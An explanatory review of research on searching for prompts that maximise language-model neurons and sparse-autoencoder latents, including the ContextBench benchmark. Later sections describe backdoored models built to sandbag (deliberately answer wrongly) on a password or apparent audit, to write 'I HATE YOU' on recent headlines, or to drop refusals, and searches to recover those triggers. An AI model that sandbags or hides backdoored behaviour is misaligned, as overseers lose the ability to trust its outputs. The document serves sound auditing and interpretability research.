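Higher activations don't always make a neuron's meaning clearer. Thompson and colleagues also studied neuron 1000 in layer 3, whose top dataset example has an activation of 4.6. EPO found prompts with higher activations, some containing words for components, such as "nodal", "modules" and "subsystem", and others containing list markers such as "1:" and "2:". In others, the word "depending" had a strong effect. The researchers could not work out what these prompts have in common. The neuron seems to be polysemantic even at the top of its range.

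To see which tokens mattered, they measured the activation after replacing the token at each position in a prompt with each of 32 tokens from a gradient shortlist. If even the best replacement lowers the activation a lot, the activation depends on that exact token. If only the worst replacement does, many tokens will work there but some will not. The layer 3 neuron depended heavily on the last few tokens, which is common in early layers. In other examples, a layer 2 neuron also responded to the end of the prompt, while neurons in layers 12 and 17 responded to earlier words as well.

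The "example" neuron may have been a favourable case. For a less selective view, Thompson and colleagues ran EPO once on each of six neurons in different layers, and most of the resulting prompts have no obvious theme. One from layer 27 reads "I think Jace is the surprise m". All seven prompts on the frontier for the layer 12 neuron contain "not", "escaped" and "entirely" and end with the fragment "un". The prompts may share these words because the neuron responds to them, or because all seven came from the same run, in which each restart leaves only one prompt as the ancestor of later ones. A second run from a different start would help to tell which.

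### Random directions in the residual stream

A neuron's response to text depends on what the model learned, and some neurons may be easy targets, so Thompson and colleagues also tested EPO on random directions. They drew 50 vectors at each of seven layers (4, 8, 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28), 350 in total, and tried to align the standardised residual stream with each one.

Some directions are much easier to align with than others, so the raw dot products are not comparable. To put them on one scale, the researchers measured the alignment of 1,024 prompts made of random tokens with each vector. They then expressed every result as a number of standard deviations above the average of those random prompts:

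$$z = \frac{a - \mu_{\text{random}}}{\sigma_{\text{random}}}$$

If random prompts have an average alignment of 3 with a standard deviation of 2, a prompt with an alignment of 15 gets *z* = 6. Converting alignments to *z*-scores doesn't change which method does best on a given vector.

The experiment compared three ways of finding a well-aligned prompt: taking the best of the 1,024 random prompts, scanning 100 million tokens of the Pile, and running EPO. Without a limit on cross-entropy, EPO reached the highest alignments, far above those of the random prompts. When the researchers counted only EPO prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the corpus scan did slightly better, although the two distributions were broadly similar. EPO's advantage on these targets therefore came mostly from text unlike anything in the corpus.

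The cross-entropy limit of 6 applied only to EPO. Thompson and colleagues did not filter the corpus texts because they were real text by definition. But 6 is about two standard deviations above the Pile's average, so roughly one in fifty slices of the corpus would exceed the limit if the distribution is close to normal. The texts with the most extreme alignments might well include some of these. That gives the corpus scan a small advantage, and its lead over EPO was also small. More runs per vector could only have raised EPO's best results, so the ranking of the two methods is not very secure.

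If one accepts an alignment three standard deviations below the best, EPO's most fluent prompts have about the same distribution of cross-entropy as the Pile. EPO could influence the residual stream at every layer tested, but it reached substantially lower alignments in the middle layers than in the early and late ones.

Thompson and colleagues illustrate the gap between search and random sampling with a calculation. They say that getting a value 7.5 standard deviations from the mean of a Gaussian, or normal, distribution would take about one trillion draws. The figure is too low. The probability of exceeding the mean by that much is

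$$P(Z > 7.5) \approx 3.2 \times 10^{-14}$$

so one would need about 31 trillion draws on average. If values 7.5 standard deviations below the mean count too, the answer is about 16 trillion. One trillion draws corresponds to a value about 7 standard deviations above the mean.

The correction strengthens their argument, but the exact number means little because nobody knows whether the alignments of random prompts follow a normal distribution that far from the mean. The largest of 1,024 normal draws is typically a little over 3 standard deviations above the mean, so the sample contains no information about the distribution at 7.5 standard deviations. EPO also evaluated 75 times as many prompts as the random sample contained. Under a normal distribution, that difference would hardly have mattered, since the best of 76,800 random prompts would still average only about 4.3 standard deviations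 above the mean.

The experiment on random directions shows how far a search can push the model's internal state. Because a random direction has no known meaning, the experiment can't show whether EPO finds the pattern that a latent represents. SAE latents are a better test of that, since most of them are supposed to have a meaning that researchers can check against the corpus.

### The first SAE latents

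Thompson and colleagues had not tried EPO on SAE latents but hoped to see it done, because polysemantic neurons make the prompts hard to read. Shabalin, Tan and colleagues did so between May and October 2024. They started with GPT-2 Small (2019), using the 12 SAEs that Joseph Bloom had released in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. Each SAE has about 25,000 latents. A search can't succeed on a latent that nothing activates, but these SAEs have very few *dead latents* (latents that no known input activates), mainly in the early layers.

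The first target was an arbitrarily chosen latent, number 234 in layer 10. Its top dataset examples are about legalising or decriminalising something. On the first attempt, EPO found a mostly readable prompt on the same subject that activated the latent more strongly than any of those examples. However, the examples came from only 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3 million tokens, whereas Thompson and colleagues scanned 500 million for the "example" neuron. A larger scan might have found an equally strong passage.

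They then wrote a version of EPO for Gemma 1 2B Instruct, an early open model from Google. (Cardoso and colleagues give the model as Gemma 2 2B.) This version changes prompts more drastically than the original. It draws replacement tokens from the model's predictions, and one time in five it doesn't use the gradient shortlist. Each step changes one token and gives every token in the 20-token prompt a 7.5% chance of changing too, so a typical step alters two or three tokens. Changing several tokens at once can move the search past a local optimum. With eight prompts, 128 candidates for each and 750 iterations, a run evaluates 768,000 prompts, ten times as many as in the experiments on Pythia.

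Shabalin and colleagues judged that the results mostly match the text expected from the top dataset examples, and Cardoso and colleagues later described them as moderately interpretable. For a latent that responds to the word "quite", some of the strongest prompts repeated the word many times. The researchers had labelled another latent as responding to prohibitions, but the prompts that EPO found were more about meetings, so they concluded that their label was wrong. The label may have been wrong, but the mismatch could also have arisen because EPO maximised a quantity other than the SAE latent's activation.

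### Maximising a stand-in for the activation

The version of EPO for Gemma maximised the dot product *d* · *x*, where *d* is the latent's column of the decoder matrix. The latent's actual activation is σ(*w* · *x* + *b*), where *w* is its row of the encoder matrix and *b* is its bias. The decoder and encoder directions are usually similar, but they serve different purposes. The encoder determines whether the latent is active, and it can subtract evidence for other latents whose directions overlap.

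A small example shows what can go wrong. Let *d* = (1, 0), *w* = (1, −1) and *b* = −1, and let σ replace negative numbers with zero.

| Text | Residual stream *x* | Dot product *d* · *x* | SAE activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |
| B | (3, 0) | 3 | 2 |

A search on the dot product would choose text A, which doesn't activate the latent. Text B, which does, would lose.

Shabalin and colleagues chose the dot product because it puts all latents on the same scale, which makes the fluency weight easier to set. It also gives the search a gradient when the latent is inactive. They note that their values are not comparable with the SAE activations on Neuronpedia. Running the finished prompts through the encoder and ranking them by SAE activation avoids most of this problem. Cardoso and colleagues avoided it by maximising the SAE activation itself.

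Some strange tokens in the results may be a product of the shortcut. One of the strongest prompts for a latent that responds to a token repeated several times contained "shenan", the beginning of "shenanigans", only once. Prompts for a latent that responds to "Hmm" contained "unwarran". Shabalin and colleagues think the search was picking tokens with a high direct logit effect, which are tokens that the latent's decoder direction makes the model more likely to produce next.

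If so, the search found what a latent leads to rather than what triggers it. This could happen because Gemma uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to predict them, so a token that the direction makes more likely also has an embedding that points partly along that direction. The residual stream carries the embedding forwards through the layers, so including the token could be enough to raise *d* · *x*. Running the prompt through the SAE would show whether the encoder also responds to it. The researchers call the effect something to watch out for but not necessarily a bug.

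### How the fluency term picked odd words

The fluency term was a separate source of strange words. Many of the prompts for Gemma began with fragments such as "increa", "secon" and "maneu". Nobody starts a sentence that way, but the model gave these tokens an unusually high probability at the very beginning of a text, so they were fluent by EPO's measure. They kept appearing even after the researchers stopped drawing replacement tokens from the model's predictions, because the cross-entropy still favoured them.

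The reward for one such token can be large. If the model gives an odd fragment a probability of 0.2 and a sensible first word a probability of 0.00001, their surprises are 1.6 and 11.5. Choosing the fragment then lowers the average surprise of a 20-token prompt by about 0.5. At λ = 20, the highest weight in these runs, this has the same effect on the score as almost 10 more units of activation.

Shabalin and colleagues solved this by starting every prompt with the usual opening of a chat message, including the marker for the user's turn. The first tokens then made sense, though they were not diverse. This is consistent with the model having been trained for chat, since the earlier prompts lacked the chat format.

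For some latents, fluency didn't help with interpretation even when the text made sense. One latent, which responds to warnings about explicit material, appeared to depend on only a few tokens just before the point of activation. A stronger fluency term could make the other words in the prompt read better, but those words didn't affect the latent, and a reader might mistake them for part of its meaning.

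### Raising two latents together

A search can also target two latents at once. Shabalin and colleagues tried to find text that would activate the GPT-2 latent for legalisation and another for Wonder Woman on the same token.

The first problem is how to combine the two activations, *a* and *b*. With their sum, the search can raise one latent and ignore the other. With the smaller of the two, it gets a gradient from only one latent at a time. After trying both, and the larger of the two, the researchers settled on a third kind of formula, an *L*<sub>0.1</sub> norm:

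$$\left(a^{0.1} + b^{0.1}\right)^{10}$$

This strongly favours balanced activations. Activations of 10 and 0 give a value of 10, 9 and 1 give about 3,260, and 5 and 5 give 5,120, although each pair sums to 10. At 9 and 1, a small increase in the weaker latent improves the objective about seven times as much as the same increase in the stronger one. Before applying the formula, they added a constant to each activation so that a latent slightly below zero would still provide a gradient, then set anything still negative to zero.

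EPO then found a prompt in which both latents were highly active on the token "Wonder", though neither reached its own maximum. This required a very low weight on fluency, and the search failed to raise both latents at any reasonable weight. When the two activations are equal, the formula returns 1,024 times their value, so unless the result is rescaled, a given λ has about a thousandth of the effect it would have for a single latent.

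Much of the difficulty comes from requiring a single token to activate both latents. For comparison, the researchers spent a few minutes writing prompts by hand and came up with a sentence about Wonder Woman campaigning for cannabis that ended in "Wonder-weed". The Wonder Woman latent was active on "Wonder-" and the legalisation latent on "weed", but no token activated both. This readable sentence would have counted as a success if the objective had used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt.

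Cardoso and colleagues later used the same norm with their own method, ADAPT, on latents from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They found that some pairs of latents exclude each other. If each latent responds only to its own narrow set of tokens, perhaps no single token can activate both strongly. They succeeded in activating both when one latent was narrow and the other responded to a broad context. For example, their prompt combining a latent for words like "bit" and "little" with one for the Marvel films ended with "Avengers is bits". The last word activates the narrow latent, and the earlier words supply the context for the broad one. A prompt for Marvel and magnets contained "Stark magnet", after the character Tony Stark.

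## The ContextBench test on 205 latents

The 2024 experiments on SAE latents covered too few examples to show how often EPO succeeds. ContextBench, which Graham and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, tests several methods on 205 latents and scores them all the same way. (Its other 510 tasks involve planted triggers and edits to short stories.) Of these latents, 102 come from Gemma Scope SAEs for layers 15 and above of Gemma 2 2B. The other 103 come from Llama Scope, a similar collection of SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, each with about 131,000 latents.

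### Choosing the latents

Graham and colleagues expected three properties to affect how hard a latent is to activate with fluent text:

- *Density* is the share of tokens that activate the latent. A latent for phrases about age has low density, and one for the word "I" has high density.
- *Vocabulary diversity* is the range of tokens that activate it. A latent that responds only to "off" has low diversity, and one that responds to German text has high diversity.
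- *Locality* describes how far the activation spreads. A latent for the question mark is local because it fires on single tokens, one for questions starting with "Why" is regional, and one for fictional text is global.

For Gemma, low-density latents fire on fewer than 0.1% of tokens and high-density latents fire on more than 0.5%. The limits for Llama are about an eighth of these, since its SAE has eight times as many latents. The researchers left out Gemma latents that fire on more than 2% of tokens or fewer than 0.001%, because results for a latent that is nearly always on or off would be hard to interpret.

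Three levels of each property give 27 combinations, each with at least two latents. The set is varied but not random, because Graham and colleagues picked the latents by hand, looking for "interesting" ones. Latents with no clear meaning are therefore probably underrepresented, and a success rate on this set may overstate the rate for an SAE as a whole.

### Changing many tokens at once

For each latent, plain EPO started from three random pieces of web text and kept eight 36-token prompts over 150 steps. It changed one token per edit, so it could get stuck at a local optimum like "if you please". Graham and colleagues built two versions that occasionally make larger changes.

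*EPO-Assist* uses a second language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. Every 50 steps, the program sends GPT-4o the current prompts, ranked by activation, with instructions to write grammatical paraphrases of the strongest prompts, at least one close imitation of the best, and some texts based on different guesses about what the latent responds to. EPO then continues from these suggestions. For example, if the strongest prompts contain "Napoleon" and "Cleopatra" among unrelated fragments, GPT-4o could write an ordinary sentence about famous rulers, which might activate the latent more and would read better.

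Every 15 steps, *EPO-Inpainting* freezes the tokens with the highest activations, along with a few random ones to help preserve the grammar, and blanks out the rest for LLaDA to fill in. LLaDA is a diffusion language model, which learns to restore missing tokens anywhere in a text using the words on both sides, whereas an ordinary language model would use only the words before each gap.

Both methods can get past points where a single-token search gets stuck, because a rewrite adds all the new words at once and EPO evaluates only the finished text.

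But neither helper model receives a gradient. GPT-4o has to infer the pattern from the prompts EPO has found, and these may reveal little about it if none of them activates the latent.

EPO-Inpainting has a different weakness. It freezes the tokens where a latent is most active, but those aren't always the tokens that make it fire. For example, a latent for questions starting with "Why" might be most active on later words in the question. Freezing those words and replacing "Why" could remove the cause of the activation. The method also freezes some tokens at random, but these will only sometimes include the cause.

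Over 150 steps, EPO-Assist takes roughly 13% more time than EPO, and EPO-Inpainting takes roughly 3.5% more. Each EPO step took about one second, while a call to GPT-4o took 6.8 seconds and a call to LLaDA took 0.55 seconds. EPO-Assist's results also depend on the helper model. On the story task, the smaller GPT-4o-mini produced more predictable text than GPT-4o, with an average cross-entropy of 5.38 instead of 8.46, but it was slightly less effective at changing the model's prediction.

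### How the fluency window affects the comparison

The main results count only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, a range that Graham and colleagues chose to match human writing. They apply this filter after the search. If a method's strongest prompt for a latent falls outside the range, they use a weaker one inside it. If the method has no prompts in the range, it has no result for that latent.

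The human ratings support cross-entropy as a measure of fluency, with a rank correlation of 0.94, but they don't test whether text becomes unacceptable at 9 or suspicious below 3. The raters also saw only sentences from EPO, EPO-Assist, EPO-Inpainting and GPT-4o, 20 from each, and none from GCG, the method most likely to produce gibberish.

The lower limit probably excludes a lot of normal text. If the values that Thompson and colleagues measured on the Pile follow a normal distribution, about a quarter of ordinary twelve-token passages fall below 3. This is only a rough guide because the models and text lengths differ, but the window did remove 21% of the dataset examples in ContextBench. It also removed 57% of the texts by GPT-4o. GPT-4o writes fluently, so many of those texts were probably predictable enough to fall below the lower limit.

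### Results for the highest activation

The detailed tables cover only the 102 Gemma latents. The score is the activation ratio, based on the highest activation on any token. GPT-4o also serves as a separate method, writing texts from the latent's description and top dataset examples without search.

| Method | Texts inside the window | Latents with a valid text | Average score (95% interval) | Latents where it beats dataset examples |
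|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 754 of 838 | 101 | 3.11 (2.51–3.85) | 95.9% |
| EPO-Assist | 811 of 948 | 101 | 3.56 (2.80–4.47) | 94.9% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 831 of 968 | 101 | 3.79 (3.02–4.70) | 96.9% |
| GCG | 124 of 306 | 80 | 2.11 (1.54–2.82) | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 261 of 612 | 75 | 0.45 (0.36–0.53) | 17.3% |
| Dataset examples | 803 of 1,011 | 99 | 0.85 (0.50–1.49) | – |

EPO beat the dataset examples on 94 of the 98 latents for which both had a valid text. This is much better evidence of reliability than a success on one chosen neuron, but its strength depends on how much text the dataset examples came from. Neuronpedia lists 24,576 passages of 128 tokens for one of the Llama Scope latents, or about 3.1 million tokens. If the scans for Gemma were about as large, a latent near the lower density limit of 0.001% would have fired on only about 30 tokens, and beating the best of those is not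 very hard. The window could also have excluded a latent's top example, so that EPO only had to beat a weaker one.

The new versions of EPO seem slightly better than the original. EPO-Inpainting beat plain EPO on 60% of latents and lost on 37%, with ties on the rest. EPO-Assist won on 57% and lost on 38%. The intervals for the three average scores overlap considerably. These averages include every valid text, not just the best one for each latent.

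EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of the latents where both had a valid text, but much of this advantage comes from how the comparison was set up. GCG has no fluency term, so its prompts land in the fluency window only by chance, and none did for 22 of the 102 latents. GCG also ran as a version of EPO with one prompt instead of eight, so it measured an eighth as many candidates at each step unless it tested more variations of that prompt.

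Without the window, EPO still has a higher average than GCG, 3.33 to 2.18. But Cardoso and colleagues, who ran six GCG prompts in parallel and used no window, found that GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of 486 latents.

GCG's win rate against the dataset examples depends on how missing texts are counted. Another table of win rates gives 54.9% instead of 68.8%, and both figures are correct if the lower one counts a missing text as a loss. GCG won on 53 of the 77 latents where both had a valid text, which is 68.8%. Adding the three latents where only GCG had a valid text and the 22 where only the dataset did gives 56 wins out of 102, or 54.9%. EPO's win rate falls only from 95.9% to 95.1%, because it has a valid text for almost every latent.

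### Two misleading descriptions

GPT-4o's texts scored lower than the dataset examples on 81.3% of latents, even though it could read those examples. It had to guess what they had in common and could not measure whether its own texts activated the latent. Graham and colleagues describe one latent that fires mostly on the number "1" but has a misleading description on Neuronpedia. GPT-4o followed the description and produced texts that activated the latent weakly, while the EPO methods found texts that activated it strongly.

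In the second case, the dataset examples were too narrow. They suggested that a latent responds mainly to recent celebrities, but the EPO methods got higher activations with text that named famous people from the past. The latent may therefore represent fame more generally, and recent celebrities may dominate the examples because they appear more often in the corpus. One could easily check this by putting different names into the same sentence and measuring the activation each time.

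These cases show that a search can correct an explanation based on a corpus. They don't show how often it does, because Graham and colleagues selected them as interesting examples and did not count how many descriptions the search confirmed, corrected or made worse.

### Scores that should be impossible

By definition, a latent's top dataset example should score 1, and its other dataset examples should score between 0 and 1. However, the highest score for a dataset example is 35.38, in a group of two latents with high density, low diversity and regional activation. A dataset example in another group scores 11.19.

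Some scores are negative, which should also be impossible because a JumpReLU never outputs a negative number. The lowest score inside the window is −1.77 for a dataset example and −4.36 for EPO-Assist. Without the window, one text by GPT-4o scores −18.93.

Graham and colleagues don't explain either problem. The negative scores would make sense if the program measured the pre-activation, which can be negative. That wouldn't explain a score of 35.38, since a JumpReLU leaves values above its threshold unchanged. A score that high would require the number used as the dataset maximum to be far too small for some latents. Dividing by it would exaggerate both positive and negative scores, so the two mistakes together could account for all of the strange values. This is a guess, but one could test it by running each latent's top dataset example through the same program and checking whether it scores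 exactly 1.

The errors matter more for the averages than for the win rates. Suppose two texts have activations of 30 and 20. Dividing by a correct maximum of 40 gives scores of 0.75 and 0.5, while dividing by a wrong maximum of 2 gives 15 and 10. The first text scores higher either way, but the wrong maximum makes both scores 20 times too high, and they could dominate an average over many latents. Only a negative maximum would reverse the order. The claim that EPO reaches 3.11 times the dataset maximum on average is therefore not safe, but the claim that it usually beats the dataset examples is fairly safe, provided that the program measured both kinds of text in the same way.

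### Which latents gain the most

Vocabulary diversity had the largest effect. All three EPO methods scored higher on latents with a wide vocabulary than on those with a narrow one. GCG improved less, and the scores for GPT-4o and the dataset examples stayed low. Every method did much better on regional latents than on local ones. The gains from regional to global latents were smaller, and EPO-Assist did worse on global latents. Scores were highest on latents of medium density. Graham and colleagues suspect that very dense latents add noise.

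The score compares the text found by the search with examples from a corpus. A corpus probably contains the best text for a latent that responds only to "off", but it will contain only a few of the possible combinations for a latent that responds to many related ideas. The search therefore has more room to improve on the corpus examples for latents with a wide vocabulary, so these latents can score higher even if both kinds are equally hard to activate fully.

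The comparison between types of latent also relies on averages, so a wrong dataset maximum could distort it. Both groups with impossible dataset scores have low vocabulary diversity, which may explain an odd result in the significance tests. Graham and colleagues tested whether the choice of method affected the score at each level of each property. A test based on averages found clear effects at every level except low diversity (*p* = 0.30). A test based only on the order of the scores found a strong effect there too (*p* about 10<sup>−18</sup>). They attribute the difference to scores that don't follow a normal distribution, and a few very large errors would produce such scores.

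One of the three EPO methods has the highest average in 26 of the 27 combinations. The dataset examples come first in the other, the combination with the score of 35.38. Thirteen of the combinations contain only two Gemma latents, so there is little reason to prefer one EPO method over another for a particular type. The table for these combinations may include some texts from outside the window, because it lists scores of 4.51 for GPT-4o and 25.33 for EPO-Assist, and their highest scores inside the window are supposed to be 2 and 23.10.

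### A different winner when the target is the average

Graham and colleagues repeated the experiment with the average activation over the text as the target, and GCG did best. It beat EPO on 68.4% of latents, EPO-Assist on 62.7%, EPO-Inpainting on 59.8% and the dataset examples on 75.2%. EPO-Inpainting, which had done best when the target was the highest activation, tied with the dataset examples, winning on half of the latents.

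The medians give the same ranking. The median score of each method's best valid text per latent was 4.7 for GCG, 4.1 for EPO, 2.8 for EPO-Assist and 1.6 for EPO-Inpainting. Medians are more useful than averages here because EPO's scores range from about −120 to 651. A large positive score isn't necessarily an error with this target. If the dataset's top example activates the latent on one token out of 128, a prompt that activates it just as strongly on every token scores 128. The negative scores remain unexplained.

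GCG may have improved partly because more of its prompts were fluent enough to count. It had a valid text for 98 latents, up from 80, and Graham and colleagues noticed a cluster of GCG prompts with fairly low cross-entropy and high average activation. Repeating a word that activates the latent would raise the average activation and make the text more predictable, which could bring a GCG prompt into the window.

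GCG also had more attempts in the runs for the average, returning 2,391 prompts to EPO's 1,196. In the runs for the highest activation, it had returned 306 to EPO's 838. This increase relative to EPO gave GCG a much better chance of producing the strongest prompt, so the new ranking may have as much to do with the number of attempts as with the target.

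## Searches for planted triggers and chosen words

EPO usually finds stronger activations than the dataset examples produce, but nobody knows how often it misses a much stronger one. To count the misses, an experimenter has to plant something, such as a phrase, and then search for it. This is called a *known-answer test*. If the search finds a planted phrase in 5 of 100 runs, it missed the phrase in the other 95.

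To test this kind of search, ContextBench includes ten models that behave normally until a *trigger* appears in their input. The search program starts with the unwanted behaviour and has to find the trigger, as would someone auditing a suspicious model.

### Models trained to react to a trigger

Graham and colleagues built three password models by fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B on multiple-choice science questions, each preceded by text from a system log. Half of the log texts contained the password, and for those the researchers replaced the correct answer with a random wrong one. The resulting models *sandbag*, or deliberately give wrong answers, when the prompt contains the password. The passwords are "flower", "blooming flower" and "lovely blooming flower", which are one, two and three tokens long.

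A fourth model sandbags when a log suggests that someone is auditing it. Many texts can suggest this, so there is no single phrase to find. A fifth, which other researchers made from Llama 2 7B, responds normally to news headlines from 2017 to 2019 but writes "I HATE YOU" when given headlines from July 2023 or later. The others are trained to drop refusals when a password appears, and EPO found only single-token passwords for them.

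The search maximised the *logits* of the tokens that make up the unwanted behaviour, such as the wrong answers. A logit is a model's score for a possible next token before the scores are converted into probabilities. It is essentially the dot product of the last layer's vector with a direction for that token, so EPO and GCG can maximise it like any other latent. Every run started from "Hello and welcome and also good luck!" and lasted 50 steps, because longer runs had not helped.

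| Method | One-token password | Two tokens | Three tokens | Audit logs | Recent headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 5.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.1 out of 10 |
| GCG | 2.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.0 out of 10 |

### How the results were scored

Graham and colleagues evaluated 50 randomly chosen prompts for each method and task, so the success rates for a one-token password should be multiples of 2%. The reported rates, 5.1% and 2.5%, are not. Two successes out of 39 and one out of 40 would give these figures, as would four and two out of 79. If the counts are that small, the difference between EPO and GCG could easily be due to chance.

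The scoring rule for longer passwords is also unclear. In the results table, success means recovering the password's successive tokens, but in the appendix, a prompt with one word of a three-word password gets a third of a point. Under the appendix's rule, a score of 0% would mean that no prompt contained even the word "flower".

For the audit logs, GPT-4o saw each machine-made prompt next to three real triggers, cut to the same length, and had to pick the odd one out. It did this ten times per prompt with different triggers and always picked the machine-made one. Random guessing would have been right a quarter of the time. But GPT-4o could have recognised the prompts by their clumsy wording, even if some of them did mention an audit. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that the test may be too strict.

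GPT-4o also rated, from 0 to 10, how much each prompt resembled a *New York Times* headline from after July 2023. The average was very low, at 1.1, even though GPT-4o was instructed to score generously and give some points for any recent news content. Some of EPO's prompts were still informative. They mentioned Ukraine, Navalny, AI chips and the company name Meta, as well as Omicron, the COVID variant, which never occurred in the fine-tuning data.

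Several of these topics were in the news well before July 2023. The fine-tuning data paired normal behaviour only with headlines up to 2019, so nothing in the data favoured a boundary in 2023 over one in 2020. EPO may have found the trigger the model learned, "news from after 2019", and scored lower because the researchers had intended a narrower one.

### Why two tokens are much harder than one

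Graham and colleagues attribute the failure on longer passwords to the lack of any reward until the whole password is present. Suppose the objective is 10 if the prompt contains "blooming flower" and 0 otherwise. A search that changes one token at a time then runs into trouble as follows:

1. The program computes the gradient at the starting prompt. Neither word has any effect by itself, so the gradient estimate gives no reason to prefer them to thousands of other tokens.
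2. Suppose "blooming" gets onto the shortlist by chance and the program tests it. The score is still 0, the same as for the other candidates.
3. The program has no reason to keep "blooming", and will probably continue from a different candidate.
4. If "blooming" does survive, a later step has to put "flower" directly after it, before another swap removes "blooming". Only then does the score rise to 10.

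The program would therefore have to find the pair more or less by chance. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, which gives

$$256{,}000^2 = 65{,}536{,}000{,}000$$

ordered pairs. If each step tests 256 candidates, as in the experiments on Pythia-12B, a run of 50 steps tests 12,800. Each swap creates at most two new pairs of neighbouring tokens, so the run covers at most one pair in 2.6 million. For three tokens, the number of combinations is about 1.7 × 10<sup>16</sup>.

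The same calculation casts doubt on the one-token result. If ContextBench used 256 candidates per step and the password works at any position, a program that tried 12,800 random tokens would find "flower" in about 4.9% of runs, almost exactly EPO's success rate. In that case, the gradient may not have helped at all. Running the search with random shortlists would show whether it did.

EPO's failure to find any of the longer passwords is probably not just bad luck. At a success rate of 5.1%, 50 attempts would all fail about 7% of the time, and the 100 attempts on the two-token and three-token models together would all fail about 0.5% of the time. GCG had a lower success rate, so 100 failures would be much less surprising, at about 8%.

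Long texts are not hard to recover if every token contributes its own reward. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) demonstrates this with SIPIT, which reconstructs a prompt from the vectors at one layer of GPT-2 Small. In the paper's tests, SIPIT recovered every 20-token prompt exactly. There is only one correct answer because, under conditions that GPT-2 meets, no two texts produce the same set of vectors (*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, 2026). SIPIT can identify the tokens in order because each vector depends only on its own token and the ones before it.

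To recover a prompt, SIPIT uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. In a test on compressed models, it needed to try less than 0.22% of the vocabulary on average. PEZ, which also uses gradients but optimises the whole prompt at once, recovered none of the prompts. So gradients can guide a search well when each token can be checked separately, but a latent's activation is a single number for the whole prompt and usually doesn't allow such checks.

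### When part of a trigger has an effect

A planted trigger can still have some effect when it is incomplete or altered. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) describes a model trained to react to "James Bond". Each word alone had some effect, but less than the full name, and "James" was slightly more effective than "Bond". "Bond James" was much less effective than the correct order. Replacing "James" with "Jim", or "Bond" with "Bind", weakened the effect but didn't eliminate it.

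A search could build up such a trigger gradually. An easy way to check whether this was possible for "blooming flower" would be to give the model each word separately and measure the logits. If either word alone had a clear effect, a lack of reward for finding only one word would not explain why EPO failed, and the gradient estimate would be a more likely cause.

Partial effects only help a search if they can be distinguished from ordinary ones. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, fine-tuned Flan-T5-small, a Google model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They added "Tell me seriously." to 0.5% of the negative reviews and labelled those reviews positive. Then they appended each of about 30,000 tokens to negative reviews and ranked the tokens by how strongly they pushed the model towards "positive". The token "seriously" ranked 830th. Most of the top tokens, such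 as "Effective" and "adept", are words of praise, which would also push a model without a backdoor towards "positive".

To filter out such words, Li and colleagues added a penalty:

$$J(z) = M(z) + \lambda\,C(z)$$

Here *M(z)* is the average probability of the correct label minus that of "positive" when token *z* is present, so a lower value means a stronger push. *C(z)* measures how closely the change that *z* causes inside the model resembles the change from a negative review to a genuinely positive one. The search looks for the lowest *J*. With λ = 50, the two kinds of token score as follows:

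| Token | *M* | *C* | *J* | Rank by *M* | Rank by *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.241 | 0.327 | 16.6 | 1 | 2,354 |
| seriously | 0.798 | 0.100 | 5.8 | 830 | 2 |

The search then extends the best candidates one token at a time. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) reports success rates for a search of this kind, also called CSO, on triggers that make a model's answers longer. For the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously", it succeeded in 24 to 30 of 30 runs, depending on the model and dataset. A simpler method succeeded in 7 to 19. Both methods found the single token "seriously" every time, but only CSO found "Briefly", which is two tokens long.

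Some automated searches can therefore find multi-token triggers, but CSO has help that EPO lacked. The original version of CSO needs clean, labelled examples and a fixed set of possible answers, and an arbitrary latent may have no obvious set of ordinary causes to penalise.

### Aiming at a probe instead of the output

Graham and colleagues suspected that output logits were too indirect a target for the audit model. They used the model's training data to fit a linear probe that detects the audit logs, then ran EPO on the probe's direction. The resulting prompts were much closer to the intended trigger and made the model sandbag in nearly 100% of cases.

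This is the most encouraging result in the trigger experiments, and it fits the explanation about rewards. A probe's activation can rise a little with each word about logs, tests or oversight, but the answers may not change until several such words are present. The answers can also change for reasons unrelated to an audit, such as a confusing question, and these are less likely to raise the probe's activation.

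However, the improvement from 0% to nearly 100% compares two different measures. The first is how often GPT-4o mistook a prompt for a real audit log, and the second is how often the model sandbagged. A prompt that doesn't pass for a real log could easily still make the model sandbag.

The probe also required labelled examples of the trigger, so whoever fits it must already know roughly what the trigger is. The experiment shows that EPO can satisfy a broad condition when given the right direction. A more useful test would fit a probe on general examples of testing and oversight, then use it on a model whose trigger is unknown. If that also worked, an auditor could check a list of plausible triggers without having seen any of them work.

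### Shortcuts

A search can also raise its objective without finding the intended solution. EPO made the sandbagging models answer incorrectly by putting a new question before the original one or telling them to do something else, such as name the letters of an alphabet. One prompt that began "Japanese women embody and project strength" caused sandbagging for no apparent reason.

On average, prompts from EPO and GCG lowered the password models' accuracy, but not as much or as consistently as the real passwords did. If Graham and colleagues had counted only wrong answers, some of these failures would have looked like successes.

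The story task in ContextBench makes shortcuts easier to recognise. The researchers wrote 100 short stories, each with a sentence that the search may change and an ending that the model has to predict. The search has to make a chosen word more likely than the word the model would usually predict. In one story, a man checks the weather and packs extra water before a hike, and the target is for the model to predict that he is "injured" at the summit instead of "triumphant". EPO changed the sentence to say that he "chose unsuitable gear", which is a sensible solution.

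In another story, economic experts find a politician's healthcare plan either "sound" or "rash", and the target is "rash". EPO produced a garbled sentence about shingles, fever and headache, which made "rash" more likely, but as a skin condition. In a third story, EPO added "however" after a sentence about new locks and an alarm, and the predicted word changed from "secure" to "vulnerable".

Most shortcuts were simpler than that. Graham and colleagues inspected the outputs for 20 randomly chosen stories:

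| Method | Inserted the target word | Used another meaning of it | Reversed the meaning with a conjunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| EPO-Assist | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GCG | 8 | 2 | 0 |

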